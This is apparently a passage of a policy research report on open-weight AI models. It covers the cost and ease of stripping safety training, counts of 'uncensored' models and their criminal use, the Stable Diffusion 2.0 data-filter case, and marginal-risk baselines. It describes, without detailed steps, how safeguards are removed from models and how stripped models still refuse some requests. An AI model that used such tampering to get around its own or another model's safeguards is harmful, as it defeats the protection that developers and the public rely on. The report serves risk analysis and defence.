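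| Taking over a small, undefended network | Kimi K3, one attempt in ten | $1,300 to $3,600 per success |
| Taking over a hardened network | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards off | Not for sale |
| Laboratory work on viruses by a novice | None shown to help much | Limited by skill |

The Kimi K3 range is the cost of a 100-million-token task, $126 to $357, divided by the model's one-in-ten success rate. That rate is so uncertain that the true cost per success could be several times higher or lower.

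Open models catch up with closed ones quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra came out that September. If the lag stays between four and eight months, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra between January and May 2027. Whether attackers could use that model without tampering depends on its developer. For hacking, Z.ai's and Moonshot's recent releases suggest that they might well be able to. For the most sensitive biology, GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, so an attacker may still need to tamper, and a safeguard that survived tampering would still deny them some help.

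## Whether people choose ready-made or stripped models

Someone who wants help that GLM-5.2 refuses can strip the model of its safeguards or download a copy that somebody else has stripped. Either option takes fairly little money and time. This suggests that models released with little safety training add little to the supply of models without safeguards, since stripped copies of every popular open-weight model would appear within days of its release. The argument is weaker on quality, and most of the evidence on what people use does not separate stripped models from ready-made ones.

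### What stripping costs

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Another team made Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request after about an hour of computing on a consumer graphics card. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times stripped Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion weights, in under ten minutes without specialist hardware in May 2026. The altered model answered questions that the original refused.

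Stripping a model also takes less skill than it used to. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company 10a Labs, it took working knowledge of the model's internals until November 2025, when a developer published a free tool that automates the job. The study counted about 89 newly stripped models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

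All popular open models seem to be vulnerable to tampering. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and FAR.AI tried various attacks on 21 leading open-weight models and succeeded in tampering with all of them.

Most people who want a stripped model can download one instead of making one themselves. Tech Against Terrorism found that stripped copies of popular models appear online less than three days after release, according to CBS News. In one case this summer, copies advertised as stripped versions of an Alibaba model appeared within a day.

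| | Ready-made release | Someone else's stripped copy | Stripping a model oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, besides running the model | None | None | From nothing to about $200 |
| Skill | Enough to install a program | Enough to install a program | Enough to run an automated tool, and more for very large models |
| Time | None | Up to three days' wait for popular models | Minutes to about an hour |
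| Lost quality | None from stripping, but few models to choose from | Small to moderate, and hard to judge in advance | Small to moderate |

The figures for stripping a model yourself come from models of up to 70 billion weights. GLM-5.2 is about ten times that size and Kimi K3 forty times, so stripping them takes far more hardware. At the rental prices given earlier, ten hours on a server large enough to hold the model would cost about $200 for GLM-5.2 and $640 for Kimi K3. That would be a small added expense for a criminal group that expects to spend thousands of dollars running the model. The group would still need someone able to strip a model that large, or a copy from someone who had already done it.

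#### How well stripped models work

Stripping rarely removes every refusal. Sokhansanj sent 50 harmful requests to 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones, all small enough to run on high-end consumer hardware. The stripped models complied at least partly with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models that uploaders had stripped with one common technique. These models responded to 68.0% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from.

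A typical stripped model still refuses a fifth to a third of harmful requests, while Mistral's first chat model refused one in 20 in Messenger's test. The requests differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that people do not need to strip a model to get one that rarely refuses. Any advantage of a stripped model would be greater ability.

How much ability a stripped model keeps depends on the method used to strip it. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the stripped models' answers were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. His conclusion that nobody has to give up capability to get compliance goes beyond this result, because an answer can make sense and still be worse than the original model's. Dombrowski and colleagues measured quality and found a marked loss with only one of their two methods.

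Even the capability lost by stripping a model could be smaller than the loss from settling for a ready-made one. In March 2025, Nous Research's low-refusal model scored far below the best open model of similar size on Artificial Analysis's general index. The two losses can't be compared directly because researchers measured them on different scales, but a stripped copy of the better model would very probably have been more useful for difficult tasks.

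### Counting stripped models

NPR reported in May 2026 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped with the common technique that Lin and colleagues tested, up from about 600 in 2024. Other counts differ because they cover other techniques, treat repackaged copies differently or include models that never had safeguards.

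| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's listing, reported by WXXI News | 2024 | Models stripped with one common technique | About 600 |
| Same | May 2026 | Same | Over 6,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or descriptions | 8,608 |
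| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Newly altered models | 3,471 |
| Same | Same | Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Tech Against Terrorism, reported by CBS News | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

A repository is the folder in which an uploader publishes a model, and the same model can appear in many repositories. Garcia and colleagues found that other users repackage each newly altered model an average of 2.4 times, mostly to make it fit on home computers. If that ratio holds for Tech Against Terrorism's 29,000 repositories, they contain roughly 8,500 different models.

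Growth alone probably doesn't explain the rise to 29,000. Garcia and colleagues counted 12,360 repositories by early March 2026, including merged models and datasets, when uploads were peaking at about 1,000 a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about 19,000 by late September. The other 10,000 must come from faster uploading, a broader definition, or both.

All these counts rely heavily on what uploaders write about their models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also describes models made for writing fiction. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the search results and did not check its decisions against human ones. But a count of Hugging Face also misses private copies and copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list were also on at least one of five other platforms. Takedowns reduce the count more than they reduce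 the supply. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, one account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but its copies still circulate.

### What downloads measure

By September 2025, people and programs had downloaded the models in Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories 43.1 million times, compared with 38.4 million downloads for a single ordinary chat model from Alibaba with 7 billion weights. The developer of the automated stripping tool told the Financial Times that models made with it had reached 13 million downloads by May 2026. He has an interest in reporting a high number, and The Irish Times gives no independent check of it.

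Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, partly because programs on fresh cloud machines download the same model repeatedly. A single download can also serve thousands of people if someone builds a website on the model. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of Sokhansanj's repositories.

Lin and colleagues' list includes both ready-made and stripped models, so it allows a rough comparison. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total. Mistral's first base model had the most, at about 20 million. Two Mistral chat models and four older base models from the research group EleutherAI were also in the top ten, and the seven together had about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

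Ready-made models are downloaded very often, but Mistral 7B's 73 million downloads don't show how many people chose it because it didn't refuse. It was among the best small models of its day, and developers used it for all kinds of ordinary work, so the downloads mostly reflect its general popularity.

### Which models people strip

Garcia and colleagues traced 57% of the altered models on Hugging Face to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each made up roughly 30% of the total, Google's Gemma 10% and Mistral 9%.

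About 70% of the altered models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All three had substantial safety training, at least in their chat versions, and they refused most harmful requests in English and other major languages in the tests described earlier. A much smaller share comes from Mistral, whose early models hardly refused anything.

Some of these models may not be stripped models as defined here, because people also tune the base versions that Meta and Alibaba publish, which have no refusals to remove. Lin and colleagues' list includes a Nous Research chat model tuned from Mistral's base model. It belongs with the ready-made releases, although a keyword search would group it with stripped copies of Llama.

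Models of 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the altered ones, and Sokhansanj found a sharp peak at about 8 billion, a size that suits a gaming computer. Mistral 7B, which is about that size and had no refusals to remove, had been available since 2023, but people kept stripping Llama and Qwen. They may have wanted a newer or better model, or stripping may have become so easy that they didn't consider the alternative. Garcia and colleagues report that one company that sells access to AI models commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model. Newer Mistral models refuse more than the first ones did, so this company may have had refusals to remove.

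Microsoft's Phi models are the closest thing to evidence on what people do when stripping gets harder. Their share of the altered models fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept publishing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that people had found Phi's safeguards hard to remove. If he is right, they switched to other models they could strip rather than to ready-made ones, since the shares of Qwen and Gemma roughly doubled or tripled over the same period. Phi may also have become less popular for other reasons.

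### Criminal and extremist use

Sexual role-play is the most common service researchers have found running on models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications built on such models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering more than one service. Seventy-one per cent of the applications also let users choose safety-trained or closed models, such as GPT-4o. Operators can offer several models, so they do not have to decide which kind is best.

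On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned these models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users taught readers to build their own alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The sellers of one of the earliest criminal chatbots claimed that it ran on GPT-J-6B, a base model from EleutherAI. If that is true, it is a clear case of a criminal service choosing a ready-made model, because GPT-J-6B had no refusals to strip. But criminal sellers may well lie about their products, and GPT-J-6B is so old and small that we can't infer much from its use about what a seller would choose today.

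Garcia and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and found 1,643 projects that use or recommend a model without safeguards. GPT-5 classed 411 of these, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could have legitimate uses. Publishing a project does not establish that anyone used it to cause harm.

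About 30% of the projects use a single family of altered models, mainly because a popular installation service offers it by default. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, months before the automated stripping tool came out. Ease of installation seems to matter more to these developers than the number of models available. They might have used a ready-made model just as widely if the service had offered it by default.

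There is little evidence of extremist use. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied, CBS News reports. The chatbot's seller, a self-described Nazi, had given a stripped model a persona, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. WXXI News mentions a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" model, but nobody has shown that the claim was true.

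GNET reports that terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023, and that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted it. But GNET discusses frontier models and AI-assisted technology in general, so its account does not show that these groups need a model without refusals. Some may get what they want from ordinary chatbots.

Nobody can monitor models that people run privately, so finding little evidence that people use stripped or ready-made models is only weak evidence that they rarely do.

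### Two explanations for the same numbers

One explanation is that people strip Llama and Qwen because those models are stronger, better in some languages or more up to date than any release that complies from the start. In that case, tamper resistance would deprive people of advantages they could not get from a ready-made model. The other explanation is that stripping is so easy that people do it without much reason. On this view, hobbyists strip each new model as it appears, and a ready-made model would have served most users equally well.

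Ease and quality would each explain the thousands of stripped copies of popular models, so the counts can't show which explanation is right. Ease better explains the jump from 89 to 338 new models a month, because the tool's release made stripping easier but didn't change the ready-made models. Quality better explains why people mostly chose Llama and Qwen. The 61% of producers who published only one altered model look more like experimenters than suppliers meeting a demand.

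What matters for tamper resistance is where people would go if they could no longer get stripped models. Economists call the relevant measure a diversion ratio. Let $U_S$ be the amount of harmful use of stripped models and $U_R$ the amount of harmful use of ready-made ones. If stripping became harder and $U_S$ fell, the share of lost use that moved to ready-made models would be

$$D = \frac{\Delta U_R}{-\Delta U_S}.$$

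Suppose 1,000 people lose access to stripped models. If 900 of them do the same harm with a ready-made model, $D$ is 0.9 and the safeguard has stopped 100 people. With a $D$ of 0.1, it would have stopped 900. $D$ would probably be high for phishing, which small models already do well, and lower for sensitive biology.

Nobody has yet made stripping much harder across the field, but the automated tool made it much easier in November 2025, and that change can also help show whether people treat stripped and ready-made models as substitutes. If the two are close substitutes, downloads of models such as Hermes should have fallen relative to those of other models as stripped copies became more common. Hermes downloads should have been largely unaffected if the two serve different needs. Hugging Face shows only all-time downloads and those of the past month, so this comparison requires someone to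 have saved the monthly figures.

Researchers could also check whether model families with higher refusal rates are stripped more often, measured as the number of stripped copies divided by the number of ordinary downloads. If people strip models with little safety training as often as models with a lot, habit and ease are the likely reasons. If they mostly strip models that refuse a lot, they want something they can't get from the released version. Researchers would have to exclude models built from base versions, which existing counts include.

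Logs of actual requests would be better still. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics studied widely used image tools on Hugging Face and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Similar logs for text models would have to record which model each user picked when both ready-made and stripped models were available.

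Request logs from a public site would still not cover people who run models in private, for whom stripped and ready-made models matter most. Police records could cover some of them. When officers seize a computer in a fraud or terrorism case, they could note which models it held, whether anyone had altered them, and what the suspect had asked them. A few hundred such cases would be better evidence of which kind of model criminals choose than another count of repositories.

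## Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the users who stayed with version 1.5

Image generators provide an earlier test of what people do when a developer releases a safer open model and a less restricted one remains available. In November 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, published Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions, after filtering sexual images out of its training data. A month earlier Runway, a New York company, had published version 1.5, with only light filtering. Many users stayed with 1.5, as one would expect if less restricted models substitute for tampering. But Stability AI had also changed how the model processed prompts, and 2.0 was worse at drawing people and imitating artists, so users had several reasons to stay.

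### How a text-to-image model learns

Stable Diffusion has two main parts. The text encoder turns a written prompt into numbers. The image network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left, using the encoder's numbers as a guide. To train the image network, developers take a captioned picture, add a known amount of noise, and adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting that noise. They minimise

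$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t,\,t,\,c(y)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

over a set $D$ of pictures $x$ with captions $y$. Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the picture with noise at level $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the image network's prediction, and $c$ is the text encoder, which someone has already trained and which stays fixed.

A model can therefore fail to draw something for two reasons. If the developer removes pictures of a subject from $D$, the image network never learns what the subject looks like. If the encoder $c$ doesn't turn a name into distinctive numbers, the network cannot connect that name to the pictures it did learn from. Stability AI changed both $D$ and $c$ in version 2.0, so it is hard to tell which change users were objecting to.

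### From version 1.4 to version 2.1

The first public version of Stable Diffusion, 1.4, came out in August 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said that it ran on consumer graphics cards and that its core training data was a selection from LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned pictures from the web. Its safeguard against explicit output was a separate program that checked the images, and users soon learned to switch it off.

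Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 in October 2022, according to a timeline in Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, posted the request publicly in the thread *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied there that his company had breached nothing and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI withdrew the request. One commenter in the thread predicted that restricting future versions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade".

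Version 2.0 followed in November. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced the data filter and a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which replaced the OpenAI CLIP encoder used in versions 1.4 and 1.5. OpenCLIP was developed by LAION, the group behind the training data. The new model could also make larger pictures, at 768 by 768 pixels.

#### What the filter thresholds mean

LAION's classifier gives each picture a score, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$, between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be sexual. With a threshold $\tau$, the filter keeps

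$$D_\tau = \{(x,y) \in D : p_{\text{unsafe}}(x) < \tau\}.$$

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the filter's threshold for 2.0 as $\tau = 0.1$, so the filter dropped any picture that the classifier rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe. Stability AI trained the model from scratch on what was left. In the card for the later version 2.1, Stability AI calls this setting "conservative". A low threshold removes nearly all explicit pictures, but also many harmless ones that the classifier gives a small chance of being unsafe, such as pictures of swimwear or bare shoulders.

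Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures of people are explicit. A strict threshold of 0.1 might remove all 50 along with 400 harmless ones, leaving 550 for training, none of them explicit. A loose threshold of 0.98 might remove 40 explicit pictures and 5 harmless ones, leaving 955, about 1% of them explicit.

These numbers are invented, but the real filter had this problem. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users therefore had to work harder to get similar pictures of people.

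#### Two weeks of complaints

*A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* (Whiddington, 2022) reported that users called the new version "censorship". They complained about the lack of nudity, but also about worse pictures of people and the loss of artists' styles. Many believed Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the training data. The company denied this and said it had changed how the software encoded and retrieved data, according to Creative Bloq.

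According to The Decoder, Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, defended the filter by saying that users could add sexual content through further training, and that this was easier than removing it afterwards. He also said that no critic could explain why a company should publish a model that had learned from both sexual images and pictures of children.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. The company kept the new encoder and trained 2.0 further on the same dataset, but loosened the filter threshold to 0.98. One of the two versions had 220,000 extra training steps at this setting, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. Stability AI said that the filter still removed adult content but made fewer false detections, and that many old prompts worked again. A threshold of 0.98 keeps even a picture that scores 0.97, but it could still remove most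 explicit pictures if the classifier usually gives them scores very close to 1.

| Version | Published | Publisher | Text encoder | Filter on sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | Original research group, with Runway and Stability AI | OpenAI's CLIP | Light |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway | OpenAI's CLIP | Light |
| 2.0 | November 2022 | Stability AI | OpenCLIP | Dropped scores of 0.1 and above |
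| 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Stability AI | OpenCLIP | Dropped scores of 0.98 and above in the added training |

### How many users stayed

No one seems to have tracked individual users, so the evidence comes from the numbers of downloads, likes and user-built add-ons. All three are much higher for version 1.5 than for 2.0.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported more than 3 million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 a month on Hugging Face around the start of 2025. The two most popular Stable Diffusion models there were 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI published after 2.1. Together they had about 5 million downloads a month. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 were less popular, although both were free and newer than 1.5.

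Likes also favor version 1.5, but they are less reliable evidence. In May 2024 the official 1.5 repository had about 10,700 likes, according to the header above elit333's *Delete v1-5-pruned.ckpt* (2023), compared with 1,840 for 2.0 on Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2*. This ratio of nearly six to one overstates the gap because version 2.1 replaced 2.0 within two weeks and had its own repositories. One of them, Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, had 689 likes in September 2025.

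The best evidence that users stayed with version 1.5 is the adapters people built. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that teaches an image model a style, an object or a person, and it works only with a base model of matching design. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) presents data on 221,304 adapters from Civitai, the main site for sharing image models. Of the 30 with the most downloads in January 2025, 22 were for 1.5, three were for Pony, a popular derivative model, two were for SDXL, one was listed as "other", and two had no base model listed. None of the 30 listed 2.0 or 2.1.

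Lifetime download counts favour older adapters, which have had more time to collect downloads. That could explain why version 1.5 was ahead of SDXL, but it hardly explains 1.5's large lead over 2.0, which came out only a month after 1.5. Civitai opened in November 2022, so its users could choose either version almost from the beginning.

### The removal of 1.5 in 2024

In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material. Thiel described version 1.5 as "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery" and later called for the withdrawal of models that were trained on the contaminated data and could still produce abuse images.

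Runway deleted the official 1.5 repository from Hugging Face in August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Runway did not mention Thiel's findings in the quoted part of its statement.

The deletion broke links and automated set-ups for a while. A user whose download had stopped working asked for help in aki0327's *\[License Agreement Error\] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* and quickly learned of a copy with the same content. In November 2025, more than a year after the deletion, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads in the latest month for one such copy. The 3 million a month that Hawkins and colleagues reported also dates from after the deletion, so removing the official copy had at most a small effect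 on supply.

No one could recall the copies on people's own computers in any case, as Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Fortune (2023): "We can't take that back."

### Which models people used for abuse

Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, wrote a case study on offenders for Partnership on AI (2024), an industry and civil society group. In November 2024, two years after Stability AI released 2.0, models built on 1.5 were still the most popular way to make child sexual abuse material in the dark web communities Thorn described. AI-made files were less than 1% of a sample from June 2023, so at that time the models were adding to a much larger existing problem. That sample is too old to show how large the problem is now.

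For images of identifiable people, the version matters less. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which indicates that a model reproduces a real person's likeness. People had downloaded these almost 15 million times. In a smaller sample across two sites, 96% of the models that reproduced real people depicted women. The study counted all Stable Diffusion versions together, so it doesn't show how many of these models used 1.5. Even a perfect filter on sexual images would not have prevented this use, because the person's likeness comes from the adapter.

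Hosting sites have some influence over the spread of adapters. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The others may be on smaller sites or private computers, but a casual user would probably have more trouble finding them. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* gives Thorn's advice that developers and hosting sites should both act, including by removing models whose training data contained such material.

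### Did the filter fail because 1.5 was available?

A common account of the case is that Stability AI filtered its model, users rejected the filter, and 1.5 gave them somewhere to go. But users who compared the two versions saw four changes at once. The net value of upgrading for one user was roughly

$$\Delta V = \Delta_{\text{sexual}} + \Delta_{\text{people}} + \Delta_{\text{encoder}} + \Delta_{\text{tools}},$$

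where the terms stand for the loss of sexual content, the worse pictures of people, the effect of the new encoder, and the loss of tools that worked with the old version. The download figures indicate that the total was negative for many users. They can't show which term was largest.

The new encoder alone would have annoyed many of them. Users had learned to improve fantasy pictures by adding the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski to their prompts, and Willison (2022) noted that this no longer worked with OpenCLIP. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called the new encoder the most important change in the release. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, likewise traced the loss of artists' styles and celebrities to the encoding and not to any deletion of artists. Those prompts would have stopped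 working even if Stability AI had trained 2.0 on unfiltered data. The drawbacks were partly temporary, since users soon found that 2.0 responded well to negative prompts, which list things to leave out of a picture.

Version 2.1 is a partial test of the other terms. It fixed many of the pictures of people and brought back many old prompts, while keeping the adult filter and the new encoder. If false detections had been the main problem, users should have moved to 2.1, but few seem to have done so. This suggests that the remaining terms (sexual content, the encoder and the tools) were enough to keep people on 1.5, although users may have already formed their opinion of the whole 2.x line in its first two weeks.

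The tools were probably a minor reason to stay with 1.5 at first and became a major one. In November 2022 there were few adapters for either version. Adapters for 1.5 don't work with 2.0, so each new adapter for 1.5 gave users another reason to choose 1.5. By January 2025, a user who switched to 2.1 would have lost 22 of the 30 most popular adapters. A small initial preference for 1.5 could have grown into a lasting one this way, so the lasting preference is poor evidence of how much users minded the filter.

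#### The filter's effect on the model

Stability AI's filter changed what the model could do, and Fortune reported that newer versions had made it much harder to create harmful content. But *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) found limits when it tested 2.0 on prompts designed to draw out inappropriate pictures. The paper also presented a method of the same name, which steers the image network away from unwanted content while it is drawing. Version 1.4 with this method produced less inappropriate content than 2.0 with its filter alone, and 2.0 with the method produced the least.

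The comparison is a little unfair to the filter, which targeted only sexual images, because the prompts covered several categories. It also favours a method that a private user can leave out. Users in the forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2* noticed that 2.0 came with no output checker switched on, so its protection depended on the filtered training data.

In December 2022, someone who wanted sexual images could train 2.1 further on such images, as Mostaque had suggested, or use 1.5. Some users expected others to train 2.1 this way within weeks. The popularity of 1.5 for explicit images suggests that most people used it instead, probably because they could also use the older prompts and tools. With language models, people mostly remove the safety training from stronger models, but for images the less restricted release was already good enough, and people then trained it further on adult content.

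The common account is therefore convincing for people who wanted abusive or explicit images. The filter made 2.0 less useful to them, 1.5 was free, and the encoder was just one more reason not to switch. The account is much less convincing for the ordinary users who made up most of the audience. The case shows that filtering a new model does little to stop people who are content with an older one, but it does not show that filtering made 2.0 unpopular.

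### SDXL and Flux

Later models show that users would leave 1.5 for something better. According to IEEE Spectrum, Stability AI has said that it used filtered data for its later models, which would include SDXL. SDXL still had roughly 2 million downloads a month around the start of 2025, and most of the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai were derivatives of SDXL or 1.5. A model trained on filtered data can therefore be popular if it is otherwise a clear improvement.

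It also didn't keep sexual content out of what people made with SDXL. One of the two SDXL adapters among Civitai's top 30 was for nude images. Wagner and Cetinic note that cleaning a base model's training data has a limited effect on harm from adapters, because users choose the data for adapters and mostly do not disclose it. They found that the share of images on Civitai rated above "safe for all ages" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. That share covers all base models and includes legal adult images and some that the site's classifiers probably mislabeled, especially pictures of women.

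Flux, which former Stability AI researchers released in August 2024, is better evidence about switching. About five months later it had 1.1 million downloads a month, although the old adapters did not work with it. Hawkins and colleagues found that 29% of the Flux variants in their sample reproduced real people, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants. On Civitai, people had downloaded the Flux variants about 722,000 times in about five months, nearly as often as the Stable Diffusion variants in more than two years (about 759,000). Both totals are too low because the sample included only models with the family's name in the title. Still, people who made deepfakes moved quickly to a newer model that gave better results, despite two years of adapters for the old one.

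This weakens the explanation based on tools and supports the one based on quality. If 2.0 had improved on 1.5 as much as Flux did, more people would probably have moved to it, including some who wanted explicit images and were willing to restore that ability through further training.

### How far the case applies to language models

Mistral's first chat models are the closest parallel among language models, since they remain available beside successors that refuse much more. The parallel is strongest for tasks that an old model already does well. Pictures and phishing text only have to be convincing, and version 1.5 with a good adapter could still produce convincing pictures two years later. Exploit development demands more of a model, so a safeguard on a new model can deny attackers more there than Stability AI's filter could deny people who wanted explicit pictures.

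Filtering might also drive away fewer users from language models than it did from Stable Diffusion. Sexual images are popular, mostly legal, and similar to ordinary pictures of people, so the 2.0 filter affected a large part of the audience. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, and most of its users would not notice. Hacking overlaps with ordinary work more than hazardous biology does, so removing cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably more like the Stable Diffusion case.

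Restoring what the filter removed may also be harder for text models. Explicit pictures are easy to find in bulk, so Mostaque could reasonably say that users would add them back. Detailed, correct material on making a dangerous pathogen is scarcer, and collecting it takes someone who can tell good material from bad. Image models of that period had no trained refusals, so 2.0 is better evidence about filtered data than about tamper-resistant refusals.

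Switching between language models is also easier. A user can usually send the same English request to another chat model and get a usable reply, whereas Stable Diffusion users had prompts and adapters that suited one version. This makes it easier to leave a model that refuses, but also to leave an old compliant model for a better one with safeguards, as most ordinary users presumably do.

A clean test would need two open models that differ only in the filter, published on the same day with the same encoder and tools. Researchers could compare downloads, adapters and further training for each. Moonshot had such a pair for Kimi K3.1 Pro but published only the restricted version. A developer that filters its data to keep a capability from the public has an obvious reason not to publish the unfiltered version, so researchers will probably have to keep relying on older models and imperfect comparisons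 like this one.

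## Existing weak models as the baseline for marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can argue that release is safe because attackers already have something about as good, so one more model will change little. Critics of tamper resistance use the same argument from substitutes to say that a safeguard isn't worth building. In both cases, the conclusion depends on which existing tools they choose for the comparison.

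### One model, five answers

Marginal risk, or what a release adds to the risk from existing tools, can be written as a difference. Let $r(B)$ be the chance that an attacker succeeds with a set of tools $B$, the baseline. The marginal risk of a new model $M$ is then

$$\Delta(M \mid B) = r(B \cup \{M\}) - r(B).$$

An attacker who gains a new tool keeps the old ones, so the marginal risk from a new model can't be negative. Suppose a novice attempting some harmful task succeeds 10% of the time with a new open-weight model. The table uses invented figures to show how much the model adds to the novice's success rate under five baselines.

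| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 1% | 90 |
| Search engines | 4% | 60 |
| Closed model with its safeguards on | 5% | 50 |
| Existing open-weight models | 9% | 10 |
| Closed model with its safeguards off | 12% | 0 |

Someone deciding today whether to release a model's weights should use existing open-weight models as the baseline, because attackers already have them. That baseline can't be used to judge the combined effect of a decade of open releases, because it already includes the earlier ones. Search engines are a better baseline for that. A closed model without its safeguards is a relevant baseline only if attackers can reliably get past those safeguards.

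People who agree on the facts about a model can still disagree about its risk if they choose different baselines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of biological weapons. One group of researchers found that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and another pointed out that the same information was already on the internet. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, also used the internet as its baseline.

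### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

The use of marginal risk for open models goes back to a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises the brief as comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies. Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for assessing one kind of misuse at a time:

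1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency would use a model differently.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing abuse images.
4. Present evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
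6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the procedure to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six alone showed that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't mean the studies were wrong. In their own two assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people with no skill produce them on an ordinary laptop.

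The 2024 verdict on software flaws has held up poorly, though the sixth step protects it somewhat by stating its assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3 has since turned browser fixes into exploits before users received the fixes. Neither event proves that attackers have the advantage, but an assessor would now have to argue for the 2024 assumptions.

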